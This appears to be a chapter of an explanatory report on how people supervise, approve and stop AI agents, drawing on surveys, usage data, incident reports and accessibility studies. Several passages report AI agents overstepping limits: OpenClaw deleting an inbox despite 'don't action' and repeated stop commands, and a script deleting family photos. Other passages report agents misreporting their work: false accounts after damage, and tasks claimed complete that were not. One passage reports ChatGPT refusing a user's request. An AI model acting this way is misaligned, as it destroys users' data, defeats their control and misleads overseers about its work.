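Many agents announce their next step. A user who reads "Now moving the wedding pictures" just before the pictures move may come to feel that they are running the job, although they had no part in choosing the step. The announcement is still useful if it gives them time to object. But if announcements went by as fast as the logs that first-time users of Manus couldn't keep up with, they would give users little more than a feeling of control.

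A setting that does nothing could create the same illusion. The spacebar in the ghost game was close to such a setting, since it set the ghost moving but had no influence on where it went. It fooled few people, but they could watch the ghost after every press. Software settings seldom give such quick feedback. Someone who uses a switch to tell an agent to stay out of a folder sees the switch change position whether or not it has any effect. The OneDrive user who couldn't turn off face grouping found out only because the slider moved back.

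Feeling too little or too much control can cause problems. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that operators who lose the feeling of control over equipment are worse at taking over when it fails. This would add to the problems of supervision that Bainbridge described. Someone who feels too much in control has less reason to check the agent's work.

### What people say they want

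Most Americans say they want more control over AI. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports that in a 2025 survey of US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their daily lives, and 57% thought they had little or none. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Being concerned about AI differs from wanting control over it, though the two probably go together.

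We can't learn much about agents from the 2025 answers. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* describes the second result as about control over "whether AI is used in their lives". That would include AI that a bank or an employer uses on people without asking them. A person could resent that and still be happy to have an agent sort their photographs.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a smaller survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine tasks from a list of 45, such as booking travel or adjusting the heating. For each task, they imagined that an AI system could do it completely, then answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" by choosing one of five options from "None" to "The entire amount".

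People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than their health or professional work. They wanted the agent to do more if they trusted it, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. This last finding fits Birman's view that people keep some tasks for the pleasure of doing them. Worries about privacy made no independent difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

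People who wanted the AI to do at least a little then answered an open question about how it should work. In about 66% of the answers, they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, with many asking for both. In only 8.8% of the answers, they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did, though people who took that right for granted may not have thought to mention it.

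### Wanting to see it without having to watch

Interviews give more detail on what people mean by control. For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people inside Apple, where most of the researchers work. Participants typed requests to what they thought was an agent for booking holiday homes or shopping, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. The researcher followed a script that included deliberate mistakes, a purchase and contact with another person.

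Participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen. One said this gave "a perception that human still have control". But they generally agreed that in real life they wouldn't watch closely, because watching would use up the time they hoped to save. Another participant pointed out that a stop button isn't enough for someone who is looking at something else.

The users consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. Several wanted few other interruptions. One was happy for it to log in and enter the payment details, as long as it stopped before the final click. They disagreed about how it should handle ambiguous requests. Some wanted it to make a sensible guess, while others worried that they would never learn there had been a second option.

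Familiarity mattered too. People were comfortable delegating on a website they knew, but on an unfamiliar one they wanted the agent to go step by step, even if little was at stake. This is a problem for designers because the people who most need an agent's help with a program may also want the most explanation and be the least able to judge it. The participants were employees of a technology company who had already seen or used such agents, so we can't tell from them how strong the effect is among ordinary users.

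### Regretting a job well done

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five tasks with a real agent, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's machine and can run commands, change files and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

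| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students objected, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret." In a milder case, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder during the scheduling task.

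One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because they might have wanted to add or leave out something. The agent technically had permission, but the student had approved sending an email before seeing what it would say. In the photograph job, the owner who types "delete the duplicates" likewise agrees to delete duplicates before seeing which pictures the agent will remove.

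Pochampally and colleagues argue that users worry more about irreversible actions that other people can see than about high stakes. The submission task had the highest stakes, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. But in that task the agent only identified the right files and submitted nothing, so there was little to approve. The email was also the least successful of the five results, which may explain some of the lost trust, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected their answers. The objection to sending the email without a preview is still convincing, because every student raised it even though they knew no real professor would read the email.

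### Wishes and behaviour

The survey and the student experiment seem to conflict. People in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were readiest to delegate a few areas, including communication, yet an email upset the students. People probably like the idea of an agent that writes their messages but object when it sends one they haven't read. The survey couldn't distinguish writing from sending because it asked only one question about how much of a task to hand over. The students had also just seen an email go out without their approval, while the people in the survey were imagining a helpful system.

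People's behavior also differs from their stated preferences. The students in Dizon and colleagues' study delegated deletions about as readily as lookups. Most people in the spreadsheet experiment praised being able to edit the agent's plan, though hardly anyone used the editing pane. Telling a researcher that you want to be asked is easier than giving each real question your attention.

People can sincerely want control and rarely use it, just as someone can want a lock on the door and rarely check it. A survey therefore can't show how much supervision people will actually do, and an agent that asks about everything would annoy many of the people who say they want control.

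One of the Apple participants expected people to stop hesitating over small payments, such as for a pizza, once the agent had got the first few right. That is reasonable for pizzas, but a few good results are much weaker evidence that an agent won't one day delete a folder by mistake.

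## Approving and stopping agents in real use

Surveys and interviews show when people want an agent to ask for approval, and usage records show how they respond when it asks while they are trying to finish their work. The largest such records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which for a long time asked by default for approval before each action. Most of its users are programmers, who can read a command and test what the agent has made, so they should find supervision easier than most people would.

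### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

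Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting somewhat support this interpretation. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

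The less flattering reading is that people get tired of prompts and stop looking, and interrupt more only because there is more to interrupt. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also raise the share of turns interrupted. Someone who is no more watchful than before, and interrupts once in every ten minutes of work, will interrupt 5% of turns that last 30 seconds and 9% of turns that last 54 seconds.

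The two figures are also separate averages, so most of the interruptions could occur in sessions where people still approve each action, while the automatic sessions run with nobody watching. People who disliked letting an agent run alone may have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions, so the curve could rise even if no individual changed their habits.

Both readings could be true of the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, hypothesizes that those who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely, but leaves this for others to test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on the risk and their trust in it, but also on how much time they have and how tired they are.

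Independent data show that users often supervise agents by responding after a turn ends rather than interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

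But people can object only to what they notice. A scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, and 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Some of that gap may come from differences between the projects. Something similar could easily happen in the photograph job, where the owner will complain about a badly named folder but may never notice a missing picture.

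The two sources disagree about how often the agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers they studied chose to publish their sessions and may not be typical, so it is hard to say which result a new user should expect. Users would need to watch an agent much less if it reliably stopped when it was unsure.

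### What an approval is worth

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, because a perfectly careful user would approve 98 of every 100 commands if 98 were harmless.

According to the same article, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either worked in that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that act directly on files and programs. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 people who use agents, 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of a prompt, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

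Anthropic also ran an experiment. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew the firm was assessing them but not what it was looking for. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same ones. The published counts are enough to fill in a full comparison:

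| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

A human reviewer is a weak backup for the check here. If a person had also looked at everything the check allowed, the two together would have stopped six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

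Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports another hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, that people read requests less closely as they receive more of them. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, though, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

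The testers may have checked less carefully than someone protecting their own photographs would, because the code wasn't theirs, the computer held nothing they cared about, and the firm was paying them to get through a task. But they were professionals, who should recognise a dangerous command more easily than someone who has never typed a command.

To judge the 89%, we also need to know how often the check stops something harmless, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command and still be useless. One business customer, Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. That rate sounds bearable, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

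### The same choice for people who don't program

Human approval looked much more effective in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent as it took 18 actions over a day of everyday tasks. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and two of those read financial records or personal messages.

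One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four things an agent might do: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, or open private information.

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. The 35 people in this third group faced a total of 245 unrequested actions and blocked about 40% of them, letting 148 through. Yan estimates that people who approved each action blocked 20 percentage points more and that automatic review blocked 14.5 points more, which would put those groups at about 60% and 54%. The difference between those two groups is too small to tell which did better.

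This result is far from 13.6% against 89%. Several differences between the experiments probably contribute. Yan's prompts described each action in words, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. More than a third of the actions in the simulated day were unwanted, so participants soon had something to catch, without going through 50 prompts first. All participants had also just practised judging examples of each kind of action. Finally, the experiments used different automated reviewers.

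Yan's participants also had an easier judgement to make. They had to recognise that they hadn't asked for something, while the testers had to recognise that a command was dangerous. Ordinary users are in a good position to know what they asked for, but often can't tell whether a command is dangerous. Some of the trouble with approval therefore seems to come from what prompts show and how often they appear, which designers can change.

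The personal rules failed even though these people had more authority over the agent than anyone else in the study. They mostly declined to use it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then they tended to say yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, users approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

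They saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, so a heavier load of prompts doesn't explain why they approved more. Perhaps having written rules made the remaining requests seem already vetted. Yan didn't test that, and the groups differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which feature led them to approve more.

### Why plans draw more scrutiny

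Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

One reason may be that a plan gives users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of changed files carry the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, carries very little. A person who can't read a script can still see that a plan to "group the pictures by month" is wrong if they asked for the pictures to be sorted by event.

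The timing of approval also matters. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the job and can refuse without leaving anything half done. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts about using OpenClaw, found that satisfied users had set their limits before a run or checked the result afterwards. One had a single standing rule, "nothing sends without a human". People objected to questions about steps they had already approved, and to questions that appeared where they couldn't answer them. One user ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to authorise each step by hand.

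The two rejection rates also measure different things. Someone who rejects a plan may like most of it and want one change, so rejecting it can be part of working out what the job is. Few people reject a command because they would have preferred another one. Plans may be wrong more often too, because they have to fill in whatever the request left out, and people who want to see a plan are likely to read it.

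For these reasons, the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 89% of participants trusted a currency-exchange plan that never gave the right result. Even a careful reader of the photograph plan would learn that the agent meant to remove duplicates, but not whether its script would do so correctly. Reading plans mainly helps people get the job they wanted, and does little to prevent accidents while the agent carries it out.

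### When software does the approving

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. Users no longer have to approve each action, because software reviews the agent's actions and stops those it classifies as risky. Users can still switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that they continue to review high-stakes changes to live business systems themselves.

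If control means getting fewer unwanted results, automatic review probably increases it. Besides the experiment, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't the rates across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose automatic review may have had better habits or safer projects.

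The company has an interest in these results because it is reporting on its own product. It also reports that business customers who adopted automatic review complete about 25% more code changes. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, and thinks automatic review is better. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, above all for prompt injection, in which planted text misleads the agent.

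Heavier use could also offset part of the gain. The check let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But an agent that stops less often is more pleasant to use, so people may give it more work. A user who gave it eight times as much work of the same kind would face about as much harm as before, though they would also get much more done.

Users lose the chance to consent. A general check can recognise an action that would alarm almost anybody, but a user may also object to actions that are safe by any ordinary standard, such as moving the fourth picture of a cake to the Trash. The email that upset all 20 students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues was harmless too, but they still wanted to read it first.

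People who approve nearly everything by reflex exercise little consent, but a prompt still lets them refuse, and some do. Automatic review gives them some protection against bad results, but they have less occasion to look at the agent's steps, and the company decides which actions are risky unless they change the settings. Most people with ordinary files are probably better off with automatic review than with a prompt every few seconds, provided it works about as well at home as it did in Anthropic's tests.

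*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found no way to set permissions for the browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates, so users could neither approve nor deny what the agent did there. In another test, ChatGPT refused to go ahead and cited OpenAI's safety checks, which shows that automatic review can also overrule a user who wants something done.

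Asking users to approve only irreversible actions would preserve some consent without interrupting them often. In its February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million agent actions by its business customers, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions would need to ask twice, which is few enough for users to read each question. But even when the testers were fresh, they missed most of the dangerous commands, so each question would have to show plainly what the action would do, for example by displaying the pictures it would delete. The system would also have to recognise that an action is irreversible before the agent takes it.

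### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted screenshots of an agent clearing out her email. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini, and she instructed it from her phone. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had first tried this setup for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked.

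Yue then gave OpenClaw her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started anyway. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the exchange that followed. The agent wrote that it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue replied "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything". The agent wrote that it would keep looping until everything old was gone. She typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but that didn't work either, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes by hand.

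Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her the plan or getting her approval. It also wrote that it would record her request as a permanent rule.

Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction to wait, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). An agent can work with only so much text at once, including the conversation and everything it reads. When the space fills up, the software compresses the older text into a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she thinks the summary left out her instruction. The agent may then have gone back to what it used to do in the test inbox.

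If that is right, weeks of successful trials could not have revealed the fault, and more trials would not have helped, because the test inbox was small and probably never filled the space. A trial on the photographs would have the same weakness if the owner tested the agent on 50 pictures and then gave it 2,000.

The agent's own account doesn't quite fit the explanation that it had lost Yue's instruction. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." However, her question may have reminded it, and an agent's explanation of its past behaviour is weak evidence in any case.

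*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents lose instructions. It analyses 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 28 of them, the software lost the user's instructions when it compacted a long session. In 38, the agent ignored its instructions. A better model should ignore fewer instructions, but it can't by itself follow one it no longer has. Yan, who opens with Yue's case, concludes that an instruction in plain language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. A mail account that let the agent read messages but not move them would have enforced a limit.

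The failure to stop has a more mundane cause. PC Gamer reports that OpenClaw apparently aborts its work when it receives a message containing only the word "stop", and that Yue tried several variations but never that word by itself. An emergency control shouldn't depend on exact wording, because people in a panic don't choose their words carefully. Delay matters too, since a script that trashes ten messages a second will trash 300 in the half minute it takes someone to get to the computer.

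Yue could stop the agent because it ran on her own machine, which she could reach, and because she knew which processes to end. Like Yue, Bainbridge's plant operators had to take over just when the system was behaving strangely, often with little time to act, but they had training for it. An ordinary user whose agent runs on a company's servers would have to find a stop button that works, or cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

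PC Gamer acknowledges that the story may not be real, and some Slashdot commenters suspected a publicity stunt. The evidence is mostly Yue's own posts. The loss may also be smaller than the headlines made it seem, since people can usually recover archived mail, and can recover trashed mail for a while.

### A deletion the user approved

Yue's agent never asked before it acted, but according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, Cowork asked Nick Davidov for permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files. He agreed, but the script removed the family photographs.

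Reading that prompt more slowly wouldn't have prevented the loss, because it described the planned deletion and the script deleted something else. A prompt that gave the number of files might have prevented it, because even someone without technical knowledge could see that more than 15,000 is a strange number of temporary Office files for one desktop.

Zhong and colleagues found throughout their reports that neither the user nor the agent could reliably tell what a command would do to the files. Where the reports showed how the agent reacted, it carried on in 68% of cases as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. Users did better, noticing the harm at once in 83% of the cases where the reports showed whether they noticed, and later in another 10%. Most of them were programmers, though, and a missing file tends to break a program. Ordinary users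 may be slower to notice a missing christening picture, because its loss doesn't stop anything from working.

### What incident reports can show

A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. Users can then guard against a loss they might not have imagined, and designers can fix the fault without knowing how common it is. But neither Yue's case nor Davidov's shows how likely the next user is to experience the same failure.

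Larger collections of reports don't show how common harm is either, because we don't know what share of incidents becomes public. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered from February 2024 to March 2026, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described security weaknesses or ways to attack an agent. The tools have millions of users. If they had two million, and one harmful incident in a hundred became public, about 15,800 people would have been harmed, or 1 in 127. If one in five became public, the total would be only 790, or about 1 in 2,500.

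People are also more likely to report serious losses than minor ones. Among the losses whose reversibility Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because someone who gets a file back with one click has little reason to write about it.

A victim's fame also affects whether an incident is recorded. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and its AI-generated summary classifies the case as harm to property. A retired teacher who loses as many messages as the safety director did may get neither news coverage nor an entry.

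People also lose files without any help from an agent. In *Two days ago, 5 years of work deleted from duplicate "documents" folder*, a post on Apple's support forum, a solo musician describes losing five years of albums. An old laptop had two folders called "documents", and the musician had carefully turned off iCloud syncing for only one of them. Apple's support staff could not help. This is also one person's account, and nobody records such losses in an incident database.

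A fair comparison would give the same kind of job to people working by hand and to people using an agent, and count the files each group permanently lost. The cases suggest where the two groups might differ. Someone who drags the wrong folder to the Trash makes one mistake and can usually reverse it. An agent's script can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone looks, and can bypass the Trash. But an agent doesn't delete the sharper copy of a photograph because it got bored after sorting 1,400 of them.

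Having a backup matters more than whether the user or the agent caused the loss. Suppose that 2% of people lose an important folder each year through their own errors, and that using an agent adds another 1%. A backup that rescues nine folders out of ten would cut the total from 3% to 0.3%, well below the 2% for people with neither an agent nor a backup. These figures are invented, but an agent would have to cause far more losses to reverse the result, unless it could also reach the backup.

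Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that works much like an automatic backup, holding an agent's changes apart from the user's files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less. In 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The user must review those changes to catch the damage, and people who approve 97% of prompts may not. YoloFS also protects only files on the user's own computer, so an email account like Yue's would need a separate version.

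## Field studies of blind users and of people who do not program

Most people in the studies so far could have done the work without an agent. The students in Dizon and colleagues' experiment could already delete a post by clicking, so their assistant saved clicks but let them do little that they couldn't do before. Blind people and people who can't program have more to gain. A screen full of icons is awkward for a blind person, and someone who can't program is limited to the menu options the software's makers provided. Both groups also have a harder time checking an agent's work, because a blind person can't glance at the screen and a non-programmer can't read the code.

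### Why screen readers are slow

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads the contents of the screen aloud and lets them move around with the keyboard. Because the program reads one item at a time, they may have to listen to most of a crowded toolbar to find one button, whereas a sighted person can take in the toolbar at a glance. They also have to remember what they have already heard and what each shortcut does, and they may miss changes elsewhere in the window.

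Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues measured this burden by having eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each do 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as moving a file or making a chart in Excel.

| Average per task | Sighted | Blind or low-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 92 | 211 |
| Keyboard and mouse actions | 73 | 179 |
| Actions per second | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Share of tasks completed | 99% | 85% |

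The blind and low-vision participants took longer because they needed more than twice as many actions, though they performed slightly more actions per second. About 72% of their keystrokes were Tab or an arrow key, which mostly move from one item to the next. They also tended to confirm that each step had worked before they went on. All eight sighted participants managed to record a chosen area of the screen by dragging, but none of the blind and low-vision participants did, because they needed shortcuts they didn't know.

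The gap may be somewhat smaller at home, because all the blind and low-vision participants worked on the researchers' laptops over a remote connection, while five of the eight sighted participants used the laptops in person. Two of the blind participants also found that their own shortcuts didn't work. Still, graphical interfaces are praised for making actions visible and reversible, and those advantages depend on eyesight. A sighted person who drags a photograph into the wrong folder sees the mistake at once, but a screen reader user has to listen for it.

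### Instructions that leave the user at the keyboard

An assistant can help people use a computer without operating it for them. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, which tells screen reader users which keys to press but never presses one itself. When a user asks a question, AskEase sends a language model a screenshot with the current item outlined, details of the window, and relevant passages from the software's help pages. The model replies with numbered steps, which the user can hear one at a time without leaving their document. If they get stuck on a step, AskEase also sends the model a record of the keys they pressed and what the screen reader said, and the model suggests another way.

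Twelve blind people tried AskEase on unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. Each had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for two others with whatever help they normally used. On average, they completed 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 without it. Nine did better with AskEase, two did equally well both ways and one did worse. They also reported less effort, physical demand and frustration with AskEase.

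Part of the gain probably came from participants not having to explain how they used their computers. Eight people used chatbots for the comparison tasks, but only two of the 12 participants mentioned a screen reader or asked for instructions that didn't rely on sight, so people often got advice such as "click the button". An ordinary chatbot given that information in advance might have done much better.

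The person who did worse with AskEase was a programmer who gave his comparison tasks to a coding agent. The agent finished both in under eight minutes, and he never opened Excel. With AskEase, he completed one task in 20 minutes. But the agent also emptied his spreadsheet file while it worked, and he had to copy the file by hand before he could continue.

Step-by-step help may be slower than that, but it could leave people more independent. One participant said that after a single guided run she could solve a similar problem herself, although nobody checked later whether she could. This kind of help is also limited to what can be done with the keyboard. In a separate test, two of the researchers switched off their displays and followed AskEase's instructions through 45 tasks. They completed 43, and one of the two failures was drawing a red circle in Paint, which required dragging the mouse.

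### Choices the user never hears about

An agent that acts for the user can do things the keyboard can't, but it also makes decisions along the way. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week and recorded what they asked it to do. The agent reported completing 484 requests but had completed only 189. It had failed at 113, for example by choosing the "cheapest" product without sorting by price. The other 182 requests had left a choice open, and the agent had made the choice without asking.

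One participant asked the agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price but different ratings, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others. A sighted person watching the screen would probably have noticed them. The researchers reviewed a sample of tasks with the participants, who had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of the ambiguous cases. With only four people and a few tasks each, the exact figure means little, but the true rate is unlikely to be low.

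The participants still valued the agent, although they lost precision without knowing it. They completed 40% of tasks with the agent, compared with 25% using a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

A more capable model would solve only part of this problem. Eliminating all 113 plain failures would have raised the share of correct results from 39% to 62%. The remaining results depended on something the user hadn't said.

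Morae, the agent the researchers then built, checks before each step whether several options fit the request and whether the request leaves out a necessary detail. If so, it gathers enough information to describe the options, then pauses and presents them, if necessary as a short form that a screen reader can read. Horvitz's LookOut weighed the harm of interrupting the user against the harm of making a mistake, but Morae's check has only two outcomes, pause or go on. Peng and colleagues suggest a graded score for later versions, so that a payment would trigger a question more readily than scrolling would.

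Ten blind or low-vision people did nine tasks with each of three agents: Morae, OpenAI's Operator, and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that the researchers had based their field study on.

| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time per task in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |
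| Awareness of results, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

People finished more tasks with Morae and got more of what they preferred, but each task took about 50% longer than with Operator, mainly because they had to make choices.

A test without users was less favorable to Morae. It succeeded more often than Operator on requests that called for a question (66% to 51%), but less often on requests that didn't (45% to 56%). About two in five of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about three in ten of the moments when it should have asked. In the field study, 38% of the requests that the agent reported as complete had left a choice open. If the same share of requests called for a question, the two agents would succeed about equally often, with rates of about 53% for Morae and 54% for Operator.

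However, this test counts a needless question as a failure, just like a wrong choice made without telling the user. The needless question is a much smaller problem for someone who can't see the alternatives.

### Following an agent without seeing it

Blind users also have trouble finding out what an agent has done. Operator worked in a remote browser and showed it to the user as a stream of pictures. Screen readers can't read that stream, so participants found Operator's results hard to verify for themselves. Morae ran in the user's own browser and played different sounds when it clicked, typed, needed an answer or finished.

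A more recent product had similar gaps. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *“Zooming In” on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched a low-vision engineer use Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, by voice. He liked how fluid the conversation was. But on a public administration website, Comet filled in a form with made-up data and didn't ask him to confirm it. On a shopping site, it chose a product option without telling him that there was a choice. During a long silence, he knew that Comet was still working partly because he could make out a coloured animation on the screen, which a user with no sight could not have seen. This was one session with one expert, who expected further development to fix these faults.

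Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested whether an agent could work under the constraints that people with impaired vision face. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 60 tasks under three conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard, whole screen | 78.3% | 325 |
| Keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 |
| Screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 |

The lower scores matter when a person and an agent share the work. A person who navigates by keyboard, or who sees an enlarged part of the screen, can follow an agent and take over from it more easily if it works the same way. A blind user who wants only the result can let the agent use the mouse, so these scores don't mean that it would fail that user in most tasks. The keyboard-only condition also imitated blindness imperfectly, since the agent could see the whole screen but couldn't use the screen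 reader's speech.

Even with a mouse and a full view of the screen, the agent completed fewer tasks than the blind and low-vision participants and took longer. Newer models score much higher than Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, so that comparison is probably out of date. The agent repeatedly left out only the last step of a task, such as clicking "Save", and this mistake would be particularly hard for a blind user to catch. The blind participants guarded against it in their own work by listening for a confirmation.

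Supervision takes a lot of effort even for people who can read code. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied how 16 programmers who use screen readers worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In a first session, the programmers spent an average of 38 minutes of their own effort on a task. They spent nearly 12 of those minutes reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity. Some lost track of which changes they had checked. One heard that his program had run successfully while another part of the screen showed an error, which he found only with the interviewer's help. Copilot would also announce that it needed approval for a command and then keep announcing "Progress", so people didn't realise it was waiting for them.

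After two weeks of everyday use, many participants preferred to give Copilot less freedom. In the first session, they had most often used Agent mode, in which Copilot plans and makes changes by itself. At the follow-up, 12 of 15 said they often used Ask mode, which changes no files without explicit confirmation, and 10 said they often used Agent mode. The first-session result counts uses and the follow-up result counts people, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. Still, it differs from Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand. This may be because two weeks is a short time, and because reviewing changes afterward is harder for someone who has to listen to them.

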